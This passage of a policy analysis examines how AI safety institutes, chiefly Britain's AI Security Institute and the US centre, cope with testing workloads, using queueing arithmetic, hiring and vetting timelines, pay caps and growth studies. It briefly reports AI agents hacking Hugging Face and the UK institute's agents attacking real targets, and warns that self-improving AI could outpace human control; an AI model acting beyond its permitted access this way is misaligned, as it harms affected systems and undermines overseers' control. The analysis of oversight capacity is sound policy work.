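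The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted a third passage, in which the directors said current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and found no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The newspaper also attributed to the letter a remark that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own comment between the two quotations. The directors' position was therefore somewhat more cautious than the press report suggested.

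AISI's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, says that if AI speeds up the development of AI, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can measure them, assess their risks or develop safeguards. It also accepts that progress could slow down. An institute that plans only for the present number of models would cope if progress slowed, but would fall behind if it sped up.

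Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement, which he wants to reach while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Two of these are that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, had already listed mandatory incident reporting and independent verification among ten gaps in British policy. Neither is law, but if both became law, demand for people who can test advanced models would rise sharply, whether at the institute or elsewhere.

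### Why waits grow faster than work

The work of the UK institute seems both to grow steadily and to come in bursts. A simple model of a queue shows why that combination is difficult. Suppose that a single team takes one job at a time, in order of arrival, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the share of its capacity in use. The average wait before the team starts a new job is then

average wait = service time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

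where the service time is the average length of a job. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the average number of jobs that a newcomer finds ahead of it, and each of those takes one service time on average.

With two-week jobs, the wait is 8 weeks when the team is 80% busy and 18 weeks when it is 90% busy. The wait more than doubles when the work rises by only an eighth, because a team can catch up after a busy spell only by using its spare time, which halves from 20% to 10%.

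The formula assumes that jobs arrive independently and at random, that nobody gives up waiting, and that the load stays the same for a long time. It also assumes that job lengths vary widely, following an exponential distribution. If every job took exactly two weeks, the waits would halve, to 4 and 9 weeks. Clustered arrivals lengthen the waits, and the events of 2026 were probably clustered, since a single incident can lead to letters from committees, a ministerial announcement and a new set of tests.

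An institute also has more than one team. If any of its teams can take any job, waits are much shorter, although they still rise steeply as the teams fill up:

| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, one team | Average wait, five interchangeable teams |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks | Less than a day |
| 80% | 8 weeks | About 1 week |
| 90% | 18 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| 95% | 38 weeks | About 7 weeks |

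The UK institute is probably between the two columns, because an engineer can move between several kinds of test but a biologist cannot take over a test of network attacks. A small body with one or two specialists in each field is closer to the single-team column. This puts the US centre at a disadvantage that isn't visible in its total headcount.

Losing staff to an emergency has the same effect as gaining work. An institute that is 80% busy and moves a fifth of its people to an incident has no slack left, and its queue will tend to grow for as long as the incident lasts. If a team that is normally 80% busy stops testing entirely for nine weeks, about seven weeks of work pile up. Clearing that backlog takes around 36 weeks, because only a fifth of the team's time is spare. The UK institute has not published how busy its teams are, and it paused only its riskiest cyber tests, so this example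 is not an estimate of its backlog. In practice, an institute would probably drop many of the waiting jobs, because developers would have released or replaced the models by the time it reached them.

Triage, which means taking the most urgent jobs first, shortens the wait for some jobs and lengthens it for others. If the single team at 90% moves the urgent third of its jobs to the front of the queue, without interrupting work in progress, those jobs wait about two and a half weeks and the rest about 26 weeks. The average is still 18 weeks. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2024 that it concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the best available, which is triage of this kind. Triage would help to explain how the institute could publish on Mythos in six days even if less urgent work was waiting much longer.

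Refusing work does shorten the average wait. If the same team turned away one job in nine, it would be 80% busy again and the wait would fall from 18 weeks to 8. Increasing its capacity by an eighth would have the same effect, but more slowly.

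## Why public bodies hire slowly: rules, pay and vetting

The US government took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, according to *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its central personnel agency. OPM aims to cut that to 80 days in 2026 and 2027. If the US centre had decided to fill a post when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a hire taking the average time would have started in July, the month OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

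AI companies hire much faster. Candidates in the field normally go from application to onboarding in one week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments to the British civil service. The Commission was describing what the UK institute's target recruits have come to expect. One week leaves no time to work out a notice period, so it is probably closer to the best case than the average.

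The American and British figures also cover different parts of the process. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* run from the day a manager confirms the need for a hire to the new employee's first day, so they include the time before anyone can apply. Still, by the averages in the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), the US government takes 55 days to reach an offer and another 46 to get from an accepted offer to the first day.

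### From approval to first day

To hire a research engineer to build cyber tests, the US centre would first need permission to have the post, under the ordinary route set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). President Trump froze most civilian hiring from January to mid-October 2025, with exceptions for fields such as national security. An executive order then required every agency to set up a committee to approve the creation or filling of each vacancy. In the first half of 2025, about 134,000 federal employees left and about 66,000 joined, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

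Next the agency has to analyze the job. Staff list its tasks and the skills it needs, then use OPM's standards to give it a title and a grade, and the grade largely determines the pay. An agency that often hires contract specialists can reuse an old analysis, but it needs a new one for a job unlike any other it has. Until recently, testing whether an AI agent can break into a network was an unusual job.

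The agency then advertises on the government's jobs website. The advertisement must contain 18 items, and for all but the most junior jobs it now includes four essay questions. One is about how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

Once applications close, human resources staff check who is eligible, which usually means US citizens only, and who is qualified. They rank the candidates and send the best to the hiring manager, who interviews them and makes an offer. For technical jobs, this stage of the process has worked worst. The Federation's map shows that 90% of openly advertised competitions relied solely on a résumé review and a questionnaire in which applicants rated their own skills. An AI engineer who gives modest ratings can lose to a weaker candidate who gives high ones, and the manager may then have to start again. Since May 2025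 agencies have had to use at least one technical or alternative assessment, which should produce better lists but adds the work of designing and marking it.

Well-run agencies can hire slowly too. The GAO Office of Inspector General found that GAO, which advises other agencies on how to work better, took about 103 days on average to fill its most important posts in fiscal 2024.

A British manager needs similar permission, which became harder to get. The civil service took on 44,310 new entrants in 2024–25, down from 63,330 the year before, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service appointments down by 38%*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says recruitment freezes are the likely reason. Once a manager has permission, they fit the job to a civil service grade, advertise it and run a competition. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK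 government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK institute, argues that well-meant practices such as hiding applicants' names and using standard panel assessments can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills.

Britain does not appear to publish an average time-to-hire for the whole civil service. RBS Mentor's *Time to hire in the UK* puts the average for government and public-sector jobs at six weeks, based on a survey of nearly 500 recruitment managers. This is weak evidence of how long an AI institute takes to hire, because the average covers every kind of public job and specialist posts take longer.

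### Security vetting

Vetting is the government's check on whether it can trust somebody with sensitive work, such as testing unreleased models. The Performance Accountability Council oversees vetting across the US government. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* reports that about 80% of people being vetted can start work before the full check is finished, on a preliminary decision that relies on forms, fingerprints and a few quick record searches. The Council's main report for April to June 2026, the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, puts the wait for a preliminary decision at 24 days for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearance, and 11 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those needing Secret clearance.

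The full process takes far longer. The Council projected 146 days for high-risk posts and 82 for moderate-risk ones, about twice its targets, and these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If vetting starts when the candidate accepts the offer, a research engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance would have it about 200 days after the manager confirmed the need for the hire. The engineer could work on unclassified tests for the last few months of that period, but would be of limited use to the centre's partners at the National Security Agency.

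These figures are rough, since GAO has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. Defence contractors' staff appear to wait even longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a first Secret one, with the decision taking longer than the investigation in both cases.

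British vetting was very slow in 2022 but seems to have recovered. The vetting service aims to complete 85% of Security Checks, the more common clearance, within 25 days, and 85% of Developed Vetting cases, which give access to more sensitive material, within 95 days. At the worst points in 2022, it completed only 15% and 7% on time, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, told Parliament that the service was meeting all its targets. Asked for the average times, Jarvis (2025), in *Vetting*, declined to give them, saying that the government does not comment on security matters. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, does publish its times, and lists 70 days over the latest 12 months for one of its mid-level clearances, which matches its target.

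| Stage | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed need to accepted offer | 55 days | No official average |
| Accepted offer to first day | 46 days | No official average |
| Whole process | 101 days (target 80) | About 6 weeks for public-sector jobs, by one survey |
| Early permission to start | 11 days (moderate risk), 24 days (high risk) | No published figure |
| Full vetting | 82 days (moderate risk), 146 days (high risk) | Targets: 85% in 25 days (Security Check), 85% in 95 days (Developed Vetting) |

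Processing clearances quickly does not help people who cannot qualify for one. Wallich told GovInsider that British clearance rules can prevent experts who have not lived in the country for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. AI companies recruit worldwide, so the British residence rules and the American preference for citizens both exclude people a company could hire.

### What the slow rules are for

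Governments adopted these rules because patronage, though faster, had worked badly. Under the spoils system, Americans got federal jobs largely through party loyalty or personal connections. The Pendleton Act of 1883 replaced this with open competition based on qualifications. In Britain, the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854 argued for appointment on merit, and the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act of 2010 made it a legal requirement.

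The Trump administration's essay question about the president's priorities suggests that the worry about hiring for loyalty is still current. It matters particularly for a body that tests AI models, because the test results are useful only if companies, other governments and the public believe that nobody chose the testers for their loyalty. The American rule on selling shares serves a similar purpose. It deters some good candidates, but a tester who owned shares in OpenAI would be a poor judge of whether the company's next model was too dangerous to release.

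Mahmood accepts that the American rules began as a defence against favouritism but thinks they now only delay hiring. The record of self-rating questionnaires supports this view by showing that a slow process isn't necessarily a careful one. In Britain, existing civil servants won 74% of the senior posts filled through externally advertised competitions chaired by a member of the Commission in 2024–25, according to Civil Service World. They may well have been the best candidates, but an institute that needs skills the civil service lacks can't rely on a system that mostly selects existing civil servants.

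Open advertising, real tests of skill, conflict-of-interest declarations and background checks protect people, but delay itself does not. Some of these steps can be done in days if there are enough qualified people to do them.

### What the institutes can pay

The British and American pay limits are almost the same. The UK institute's limit of £145,000 is about $193,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used for the institute's funding, while GS-15, the highest ordinary federal grade, pays at most $195,200.

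Both are far below what AI companies pay. Mahmood puts median pay for their software engineers at over $500,000, based on salaries self-reported to Levels.fyi. The Federation of American Scientists says senior researchers earn at least five times the federal cap, which is close to $1 million. Meta reportedly offered one package of up to $1.5 billion, which is far from typical but suggests that companies will pay very large sums for a few people.

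The UK institute pays well by the standards of the British public sector. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, offered £96,000 to £115,000 in an October 2026 job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. Ordinary pay rises will not bring the UK institute's salaries much closer to those at the companies. Senior civil servants got a general award of 3.25% for 2025–26, according to the UK government's *Government evidence to the Senior Salaries Review Body* (2025), which would add less than £5,000 to a £145,000 salary.

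American agencies have several ways to pay more. Mahmood lists yearly awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval, and bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval. Total pay still cannot exceed $250,600, the top of the scale for senior political appointees. An engineer on $195,200 reaches that limit with a bonus of about 28%, so approval to pay 50% adds little. OPM could let certain AI posts exceed the limit by granting them "critical position pay". The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the usual rules and pay ranges, but the Commerce Department can't.

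Even a salary of $250,600 is only half the company median. Higher pay limits would probably help most in recruiting people who want to work for the government but can't quite afford to, and would do little to attract anyone who is mainly after money.

Low pay alone is a poor explanation for the US centre's much smaller technical staff, because the two institutes' pay caps are nearly equal and the UK institute built its staff on pay that the US centre could match. The US centre does face a harder market, since one of its two offices is in San Francisco, where the companies pay most.

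### Hiring by exception in Britain

In 2024 the UK institute told the Civil Service Commission that fair and open competition was too slow for hiring the people it needed. The solution was section 12 of the 2010 Act, which lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. These appointments by exception are normally temporary.

British government departments routinely use exceptions when hiring. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments from other employers and highly specialist skills. Departments can make most temporary appointments themselves, and the Commission audits them afterwards. DSIT, the institute's parent department, made 16 such appointments in July and August 2024, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. The department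 called the number typical and said that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute.

The difficulty lay with well-paid staff. *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, an article by the Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, explains that a department needs the Commission's approval for any exception that pays at least £97,000, the minimum for the second band of the senior civil service, whatever the person's grade. The department must argue that existing staff could not do the job and that an open competition would not fill it. The Commission can approve the request, attach conditions or reject it. An ordinary engineer at the institute can easily earn more than £97,000, so the institute would have had to make this case repeatedly for posts that are not especially senior.

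The Commission and the institute therefore piloted "class approvals", which let a department make several appointments of an agreed type without naming the people in advance or requesting approval for each one. The department, DSIT, first had to show that the team had an urgent goal and needed skills that it could not find elsewhere in government. The approval covered a small number of people and specified the kind of role and the selection method, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on how it used the approval. Once the Commission was satisfied, it expanded the pilot and allowed the department more exceptions. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

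This was probably better than the normal process as well as faster. Several technical interviews were a harder test than the self-rating questionnaires that most American agencies used at the time. The AI Security Institute also lists vacancies on a public website, so hiring by exception can still be done publicly. In October 2026 it had eight listings there, four of which invited general expressions of interest from people who might suit a team. Collecting names before a post opens takes little effort and can save weeks later.

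The Civil Service Commission's public list of better-paid appointments, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, names 15 people at the institute, with notification dates between 4 April and 24 October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, several research and software engineers, and the chief information security officer. All 15 appointments are for 24 months. The true number may be higher, because the list omits anyone whose name the government keeps confidential and everyone below the pay threshold.

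The Commission hasn't published the average time the institute took to hire before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much time the class approvals save, or how close the saving is to a week. Since August 2026 the Civil Service Commission (2026) has published monthly figures on how long it takes to decide exception requests, which should show how much delay a department avoids when it doesn't have to ask each time.

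Exceptions also carry political risk. In 2024, after public interest in several recent appointments by exception, the Commission reviewed those that departments had made on their own authority that July and August. It was largely satisfied, but asked departments to justify each exception clearly and add more stages of approval. By its follow-up a year later, about half of the organisations had fully carried out the recommendations and the rest had done so in part. Extra stages of approval take time, so a scandal over favouritism in one department could slow the hiring of engineers in another. The institute's interviews and regular reports are partly a safeguard against that.

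### The cost of two-year terms

An institute that hires someone for 24 months will have to fill the post again when the term ends. Most of the people on the 2025 list will finish their terms during 2027. The institute should also be recruiting that year with the Treasury's extra £120 million, and the prime minister wants its help then with an international agreement.

If all 100 members of a technical staff had two-year terms, 50 of those terms would run out every year, almost one a week. The institute doesn't publish how many of its people are on such terms, so this is an upper limit. It can keep some of them if the Commission approves an extension or a term longer than two years, or if they win a permanent post in an open competition. One of the ten categories of exception also covers making suitable appointees permanent, though it is unclear whether the institute's specialists would qualify.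 A department also needs approval to appoint the same person under a second exception within 12 months of the first.

Short terms do the most damage where hiring is slow. If an agency starts looking for a replacement only when somebody leaves, and takes 101 days to find one, a post with two-year terms will be empty about 12% of the time. If hiring took a week, the post would be empty 1% of the time. The team in the last section's example was 80% busy and had an average wait of 8 weeks. With 12% of its posts empty, it would be about 91% busy and the wait would rise to roughly 20 weeks.

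Because the end of a fixed term is predictable, a manager can recruit the successor a few months early and have the two people overlap, if the budget and headcount limit allow two people in one post. The handover would also save colleagues some of the time they spend training new staff.

Permanent contracts would not keep everyone either. In fiscal 2023, 33,802 US civil servants quit within a year of starting, by the Federation's count. A two-year term may also attract some AI specialists who would never choose a career in government. It probably suited the UK institute in 2024, when it had a few dozen technical staff and needed people immediately. It suits the institute less as it grows, because there are more posts to refill.

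### American ways round the rules

The US government has more ways around its ordinary hiring process than the British government, and the most useful is probably direct-hire authority. It lets an agency fill certain posts without the normal ranking and preference steps when candidates are scarce or the need is critical. OPM has authorised it for technical AI jobs until 2028, and Mahmood reports that agencies often use it for these jobs. One advantage over a British class approval is that the new employee can have a permanent post. Candidates must still go through vetting and the hiring committee, and the pay cap still applies.

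Managers can use such powers only if they know about them. In fiscal 2024, 26% of federal hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities open to them, and 25% did not know about the financial incentives, according to the Federation's map.

An agency can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, it can take staff from universities, non-profits and certain research centres, and split the cost with the lender or pay nothing, as the American institute did with Reich. Another federal agency can also lend an employee, which is called a detail. A big advantage of a detail is that the person may already have a clearance. Within the Department of War, an office takes about two days to accept somebody another office has already vetted. But few agencies have AI experts to spare, and a borrowed employee can be called back.

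The administration's Tech Force, a newer source of staff, recruits technologists in groups of 1,000 for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month, so there is no general shortage of people willing to work for the government, though the figure does not show how many could test a frontier model. Agencies pay the salaries, so the centre would still have to pay a fellow out of its $10 million.

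Little is public about which of these tools the centre uses. In December 2025 CAISI, as it was then called, invited AI experts to get in touch about federal jobs, guest research and work through non-profits. The invitation describes the centre as a "startup within government" and includes a short form for registering interest, much like the British expressions of interest, but doesn't give the number of vacancies. Specialists from other agencies sit on the taskforce that the centre chairs, but it is unknown how many of them work there full-time. It is also unknown how many people the centre has hired directly or borrowed from universities since Reich left.

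Direct-hire authority mainly affects the 55 of the 101 days that come before an accepted offer. Halving those 55 days would bring the total to about 73, a little better than OPM's target but still ten times the company norm. To get much lower, the centre would also have to shorten the 46 days after the offer, by starting the checks earlier or choosing people who already have a clearance.

A slow start of two or three months can't explain why the centre is still so small in its third year. On paper, it has direct-hire powers at least as generous as the British class approvals and can pay each person as much, but its budget is only about an eighth the size. The rules determine whether a funded and approved post takes weeks or months to fill, but they have much less effect on how many of these posts exist.

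## How fast an expert organisation can absorb new people

A new tester adds to colleagues' work before taking on any of it, because somebody has to interview them, explain the tools, check their early results and answer their questions. The people best able to do this usually have the least time. An institute's absorptive capacity is the number of new staff it can train and supervise in a period without its output falling. This capacity may limit growth more than the budget or the hiring rules do.

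### Why growth uses up experienced people

The economist Edith Penrose gave the classic account of this limit in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Managers need to know a company and one another to run it well, and they can learn this only by working there. When a company hires able managers from outside, the existing managers have to teach them how it works, which leaves less time for everything else. This limits how fast a company can grow without its management getting worse, however much money it has. Once the newcomers know the company, they can train others, and the limit rises.

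If Penrose was right, a burst of growth should usually lead to a slower period while the company absorbs its new people. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues, 2011) found this pattern in Swedish companies that had grown by expanding their own operations. Companies that had bought other firms did not slow down in the same way, perhaps because a purchased firm comes with managers who already know each other.

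Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, reached a harsher conclusion about software. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he admitted this was an outrageous oversimplification. The people who are already behind have to teach the newcomers, and somebody has to divide up the work again. The number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other also grows faster than the team. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 10 people to 20 raises the number from 45 to 190.

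Later research supports a milder version. *The Dynamics of Software Project Staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) simulated a NASA software project and found that adding people late always made it more expensive but did not always delay it. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) studied 58 open-source projects and found that each developer produced less as teams grew, but this doesn't show that the projects would have finished sooner with fewer people.

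Brooks's argument only partly applies to an AI safety institute, because the institute has no single product to finish. A biologist who joins the chemical and biological team hardly affects the people attacking chatbots. One group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, but five separate teams of 20 contain only 950 in total. A manager can also give a new model to a new team without slowing the old ones, provided someone on the new team knows how to run a test.

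Some of the work is much closer to what Brooks described. After the UK institute's agents attacked real targets in July 2026, several teams had to work together to rebuild the institute's test environments, which most evaluations depended on. Extra engineers who had never seen those systems would probably have helped little in August.

Penrose's argument fits better, with two qualifications. First, ministers and Congress largely decide how much a public institute grows, so it may have to expand when its managers would rather wait. Second, a new institute inside a large department doesn't start from nothing. The British one began in a department of about 1,500 civil servants and got its first director, Ollie Ilott, from the prime minister's office. Ilott already knew how to get things done in government, which the AI researchers could not have been expected to know.

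### What doubling in a year would cost

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are not estimates for any real institute. Suppose that a body of 100 people wants to have 200 a year later, and loses 25 people during the year. It needs 125 hires. Suppose also that each hire takes 40 hours of staff time for interviews, and then a fifth of one colleague's time for six months of training. With 1,700 working hours in a year, the cost in person-years is

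cost = hires × (40 / 1,700 + 0.2 × 0.5)

For 125 hires, interviewing takes about 3 person-years and training 12.5, a total of about 15. That is 15% of the original staff's time.

Forty hours of staff time per hire is plausible for a technical job. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for each technical candidate. With two interviewers and time for notes, taking a candidate through the whole process might use 10 to 15 hours of staff time, so 40 hours covers about three finalists for each post.

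Attrition adds to the training burden because every leaver must be replaced and, if the leavers are trained staff, fewer people remain to do the training. The last column below assumes that all the leavers come from the original 100 and leave at an even rate.

| Leavers in the year | Hires needed to reach 200 | Cost in person-years | Share of the remaining original staff's time |
|---|---|---|---|
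| 10 | 110 | 14 | 14% |
| 25 | 125 | 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 150 | 19 | 25% |

If 50 people left each year, the body would spend about 6 person-years annually just to stay at 100 staff. It would lose 50 a year if everyone had a two-year contract and nobody renewed. A loss of 25 a year would mean that people stayed four years on average.

The newcomers' own output matters more than any of this. If they join at an even rate and each do half a full job during their first six months, total output stays within 4% of its original level until the middle of the year and is about 50% above it by December, although headcount has doubled. If they produce nothing useful for their first six months, output falls by more than a quarter by mid-year. In this example, Brooks's law holds as long as a newcomer produces less than the fifth of a job that a colleague gives up to train them.

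The load on experienced staff could also be well above the average. If only the 20 most experienced people could interview and train, the same 15 person-years would take up more than three quarters of their time. They would have little time left for designing tests or interpreting results, the work the institute most needs from them. The UK institute's hiring process also includes a conversation with its leadership. At three finalists per post, 125 hires would mean 375 such conversations, more than seven a week, for leaders who also have to advise ministers and answer Parliament's questions.

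Growth can therefore make waits much longer before it makes them shorter. In the earlier example, a single team was 80% busy and jobs waited an average of 8 weeks. If that team used 15% of its capacity for hiring and training, it would be 94% busy, and the average wait would settle at around 32 weeks until the newcomers began to take over some of the work.

Rapid growth is hardest for small organisations, because the burden on existing staff depends on the ratio of new people to existing ones. The US centre has perhaps 25 employees, the midpoint of Mahmood's estimate. If it grew to 100 in a year and lost a quarter of its present staff, it would need 81 hires, who would take up 40% of the original staff's time. The same growth would be far more manageable over three years.

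An institute can absorb new people more easily if they need less training. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect British assurance firms to benefit from a pool of recruits who have all trained on Inspect, the UK institute's free software. The institute can recruit from that pool too. It also agreed in 2024 to create secondment routes with its Canadian counterpart, and a tester on loan from another institute already knows most of the job.

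### The UK institute's growth since 2023

The UK institute, then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, grew faster than most public bodies do. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, the government's science department had one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience with advanced AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). That autumn, Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the total at 150 years and reported that the research team's capacity had tripled.

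Growth then slowed, with the total rising only 12% between November and January, to 168 years. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that the team had used the months after the Bletchley summit to consolidate. Two early research leaders had moved on or were about to work with the institute in other ways. This looks a good deal like the Penrose effect, but the summit had also given the institute a deadline, and the hiring rush might have ended once that passed anyway.

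The number of technical staff shows a steadier rise:

| Date | Technical staff | Average net gain since previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 | About 3 a month | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | About 2 a month | AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | More than 100 | About 3 a month | DSIT |

Hogarth's target was for the AI Security Institute to have 50 to 60 technical staff by the end of 2024. The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave the number of technical staff in May, and there seems to be no public figure for the following two years. If the institute had kept growing at the same pace, it would have had about 50 in December 2024, just enough to meet the target.

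It is hard to tell whether growth has since levelled off. "Over 100" could mean 101 people or 140, and the institute may have passed 100 well before the summer of 2026. If it did, it grew by more than three people a month for a while and then slowed. The institute was advertising few specific posts in October, which weakly suggests a slowdown, but the Treasury announced the extra £120 million only later that month.

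Only about half of the institute's staff are technical. *Director AISI*, the Civil Service's 2026 advertisement for the top job, gives a total of approximately 200, including policy, operations and national security staff. Bhatti's written answer to Parliament in February 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*, also gave a figure of roughly 200 officials, but that included the department's whole AI policy directorate. Having so many non-technical staff probably helped the institute grow, because they can take over contracts, visas and scheduling, though they can't teach a new engineer how to test a model.

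Another new government AI team grew more slowly. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for public services, started with 30 people in November 2023 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). The minister Feryal Clark told Parliament the following September that it had 43 of its agreed 70 staff (Clark, 2024, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*), a net gain of little more than one a month. It had money and approval for the other 27 posts, so something else slowed its growth, but the figures don't show whether that was recruitment or training.

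The UK institute published about a third fewer blog posts per technical employee in 2026 than in 2024. Training new people doesn't explain the drop, because newcomers were a larger share of the staff in 2024. If training were the main burden, output per person should have risen since then.

To double its technical staff in a year while losing a quarter of the present staff, the institute would need to hire more than ten people a month. Its net gain has averaged about three a month. At that pace, doubling to 200 would take almost three years, but hiring and training would take up only about 7% of the current staff's time in the first year, roughly half as much as doubling in one year would. The government may not want to wait that long. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced on 30 November that the institute would publish details of new international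 standards before the next G20 meeting, and that other countries could draw on its expertise. The current staff will have to do the work on standards, and probably much of the work of helping other countries.

Changes in leadership make it harder to absorb new people. In May 2026 the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, and by November it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and also began advising a separate government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. The Civil Service also advertised for a chief research officer, who shares responsibility for running the institute equally with the director (*Chief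 Research Officer*).

Penrose's argument is about people who know the organisation from the inside, so it applies even if the new leaders are excellent. Several of the people with the longest experience of the institute have left or changed jobs in the same year it received money to expand, although Leung at least has not gone far. More changes are likely soon. The dates in the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) suggest that the head of testing's term will end around April 2027 unless the institute can extend it.

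### Other public bodies that grew quickly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the most encouraging case. A 1992 law let it charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewing their applications. In a 2002 report on the effect of these fees, GAO found that the staff reviewing drugs and biological products had grown from about 1,300 in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001. Over the same period, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months to about 14.

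Drug reviews do seem to have sped up because of the extra staff. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* that reviews got faster as funding for staff increased, whether the money came from fees or taxes. Drug review was also well suited to growth. Applications contain similar kinds of evidence, so reviewers can apply what they learn from one to the next, and experienced reviewers can use past cases to train newcomers. AI testers have less to teach newcomers, because a test that worked on last year's models may be useless on this year's.

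The FDA's growth was also slow, at about 77% over eight years, or a little over 7% a year. The UK institute's technical staff roughly tripled in about two years. The FDA's experience is therefore good evidence that a public body can work faster by adding experts, but weak evidence that one growing as quickly as the UK institute can do the same.

Faster reviews may have missed some safety problems. The law set review deadlines, and *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. The equivalent risk for a growing AI safety institute is that it publishes on time by running shallower tests, which a count of tested models would not reveal.

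England's Covid-19 contact tracing scheme, Test and Trace, shows that hiring can achieve little when the work isn't ready for new staff. By May 2020 the government had contracted companies to provide about 18,000 call handlers, along with 3,000 health professionals. The National Audit Office's December 2020 interim report on the scheme found that by mid-June the call handlers were actively working for only 1% of their paid hours and the health professionals for 4%.

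The call handlers were easy to absorb because they read from scripts and needed little training. But the government had hired far too many for the number of cases reaching them, and in August it cut 6,000 posts and moved more of the work to local teams. By early November the service had reached about two-thirds of the close contacts people had named, short of the 80% its scientific advisers wanted. Extra handlers could not reach people whose contact details the service lacked, or persuade unwilling people to answer the phone.

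An AI safety institute could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. It could quickly hire people to read agents' transcripts, for instance, but they would have little to do without engineers to build tests and managers to decide which models to examine. The institute therefore has to add people with those scarcer skills first.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, is trying to rebuild its staff after deep cuts. It had roughly 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 and lost more than a quarter of them that year through layoffs, buyouts and early retirements. In 2026, the Homeland Security secretary said CISA needed about 600 more people. According to Nextgov/FCW's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*, CISA planned to fill 329 "mission-critical"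 posts first and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of June.

By the arithmetic above, hiring and training even the whole 600 would be manageable, taking about 74 person-years, or around 3% of the remaining staff's time. Managers could be a tighter limit. The same article describes how one official's move to the White House led to a chain of replacements, with acting appointments in two divisions and a third office waiting for a new leader. Managers who have just moved into temporary jobs are badly placed to train hundreds of new people.

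The plan is too recent to show results, and people with tentative offers must still be hired and trained. New federal employees start an average of 46 days after accepting an offer. At that pace, people who accepted at the end of June would have started in mid-August and would finish six months of training in February 2027. Former employees could be useful much sooner because they already know the agency, so CISA would do well to contact them first.

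## What money and politics do to capacity

The US centre's small budget makes it a good test of whether a lack of money holds an institute back. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop. During those three years it also lost leaders, stopped publishing its reports and acquired new supervisors, and a bigger budget would have prevented none of these changes.

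### Three years at $10 million

According to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending bills, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI in 2026, but only "up to" $10 million on the centre. The centre's money comes from NIST's general research account, which probably explains why Reich, who worked there until January 2025, could write that Congress had never funded it.

The table also includes the two-year, $10 million loan that IFP counts. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, and its official purpose is narrower than the centre's current work.

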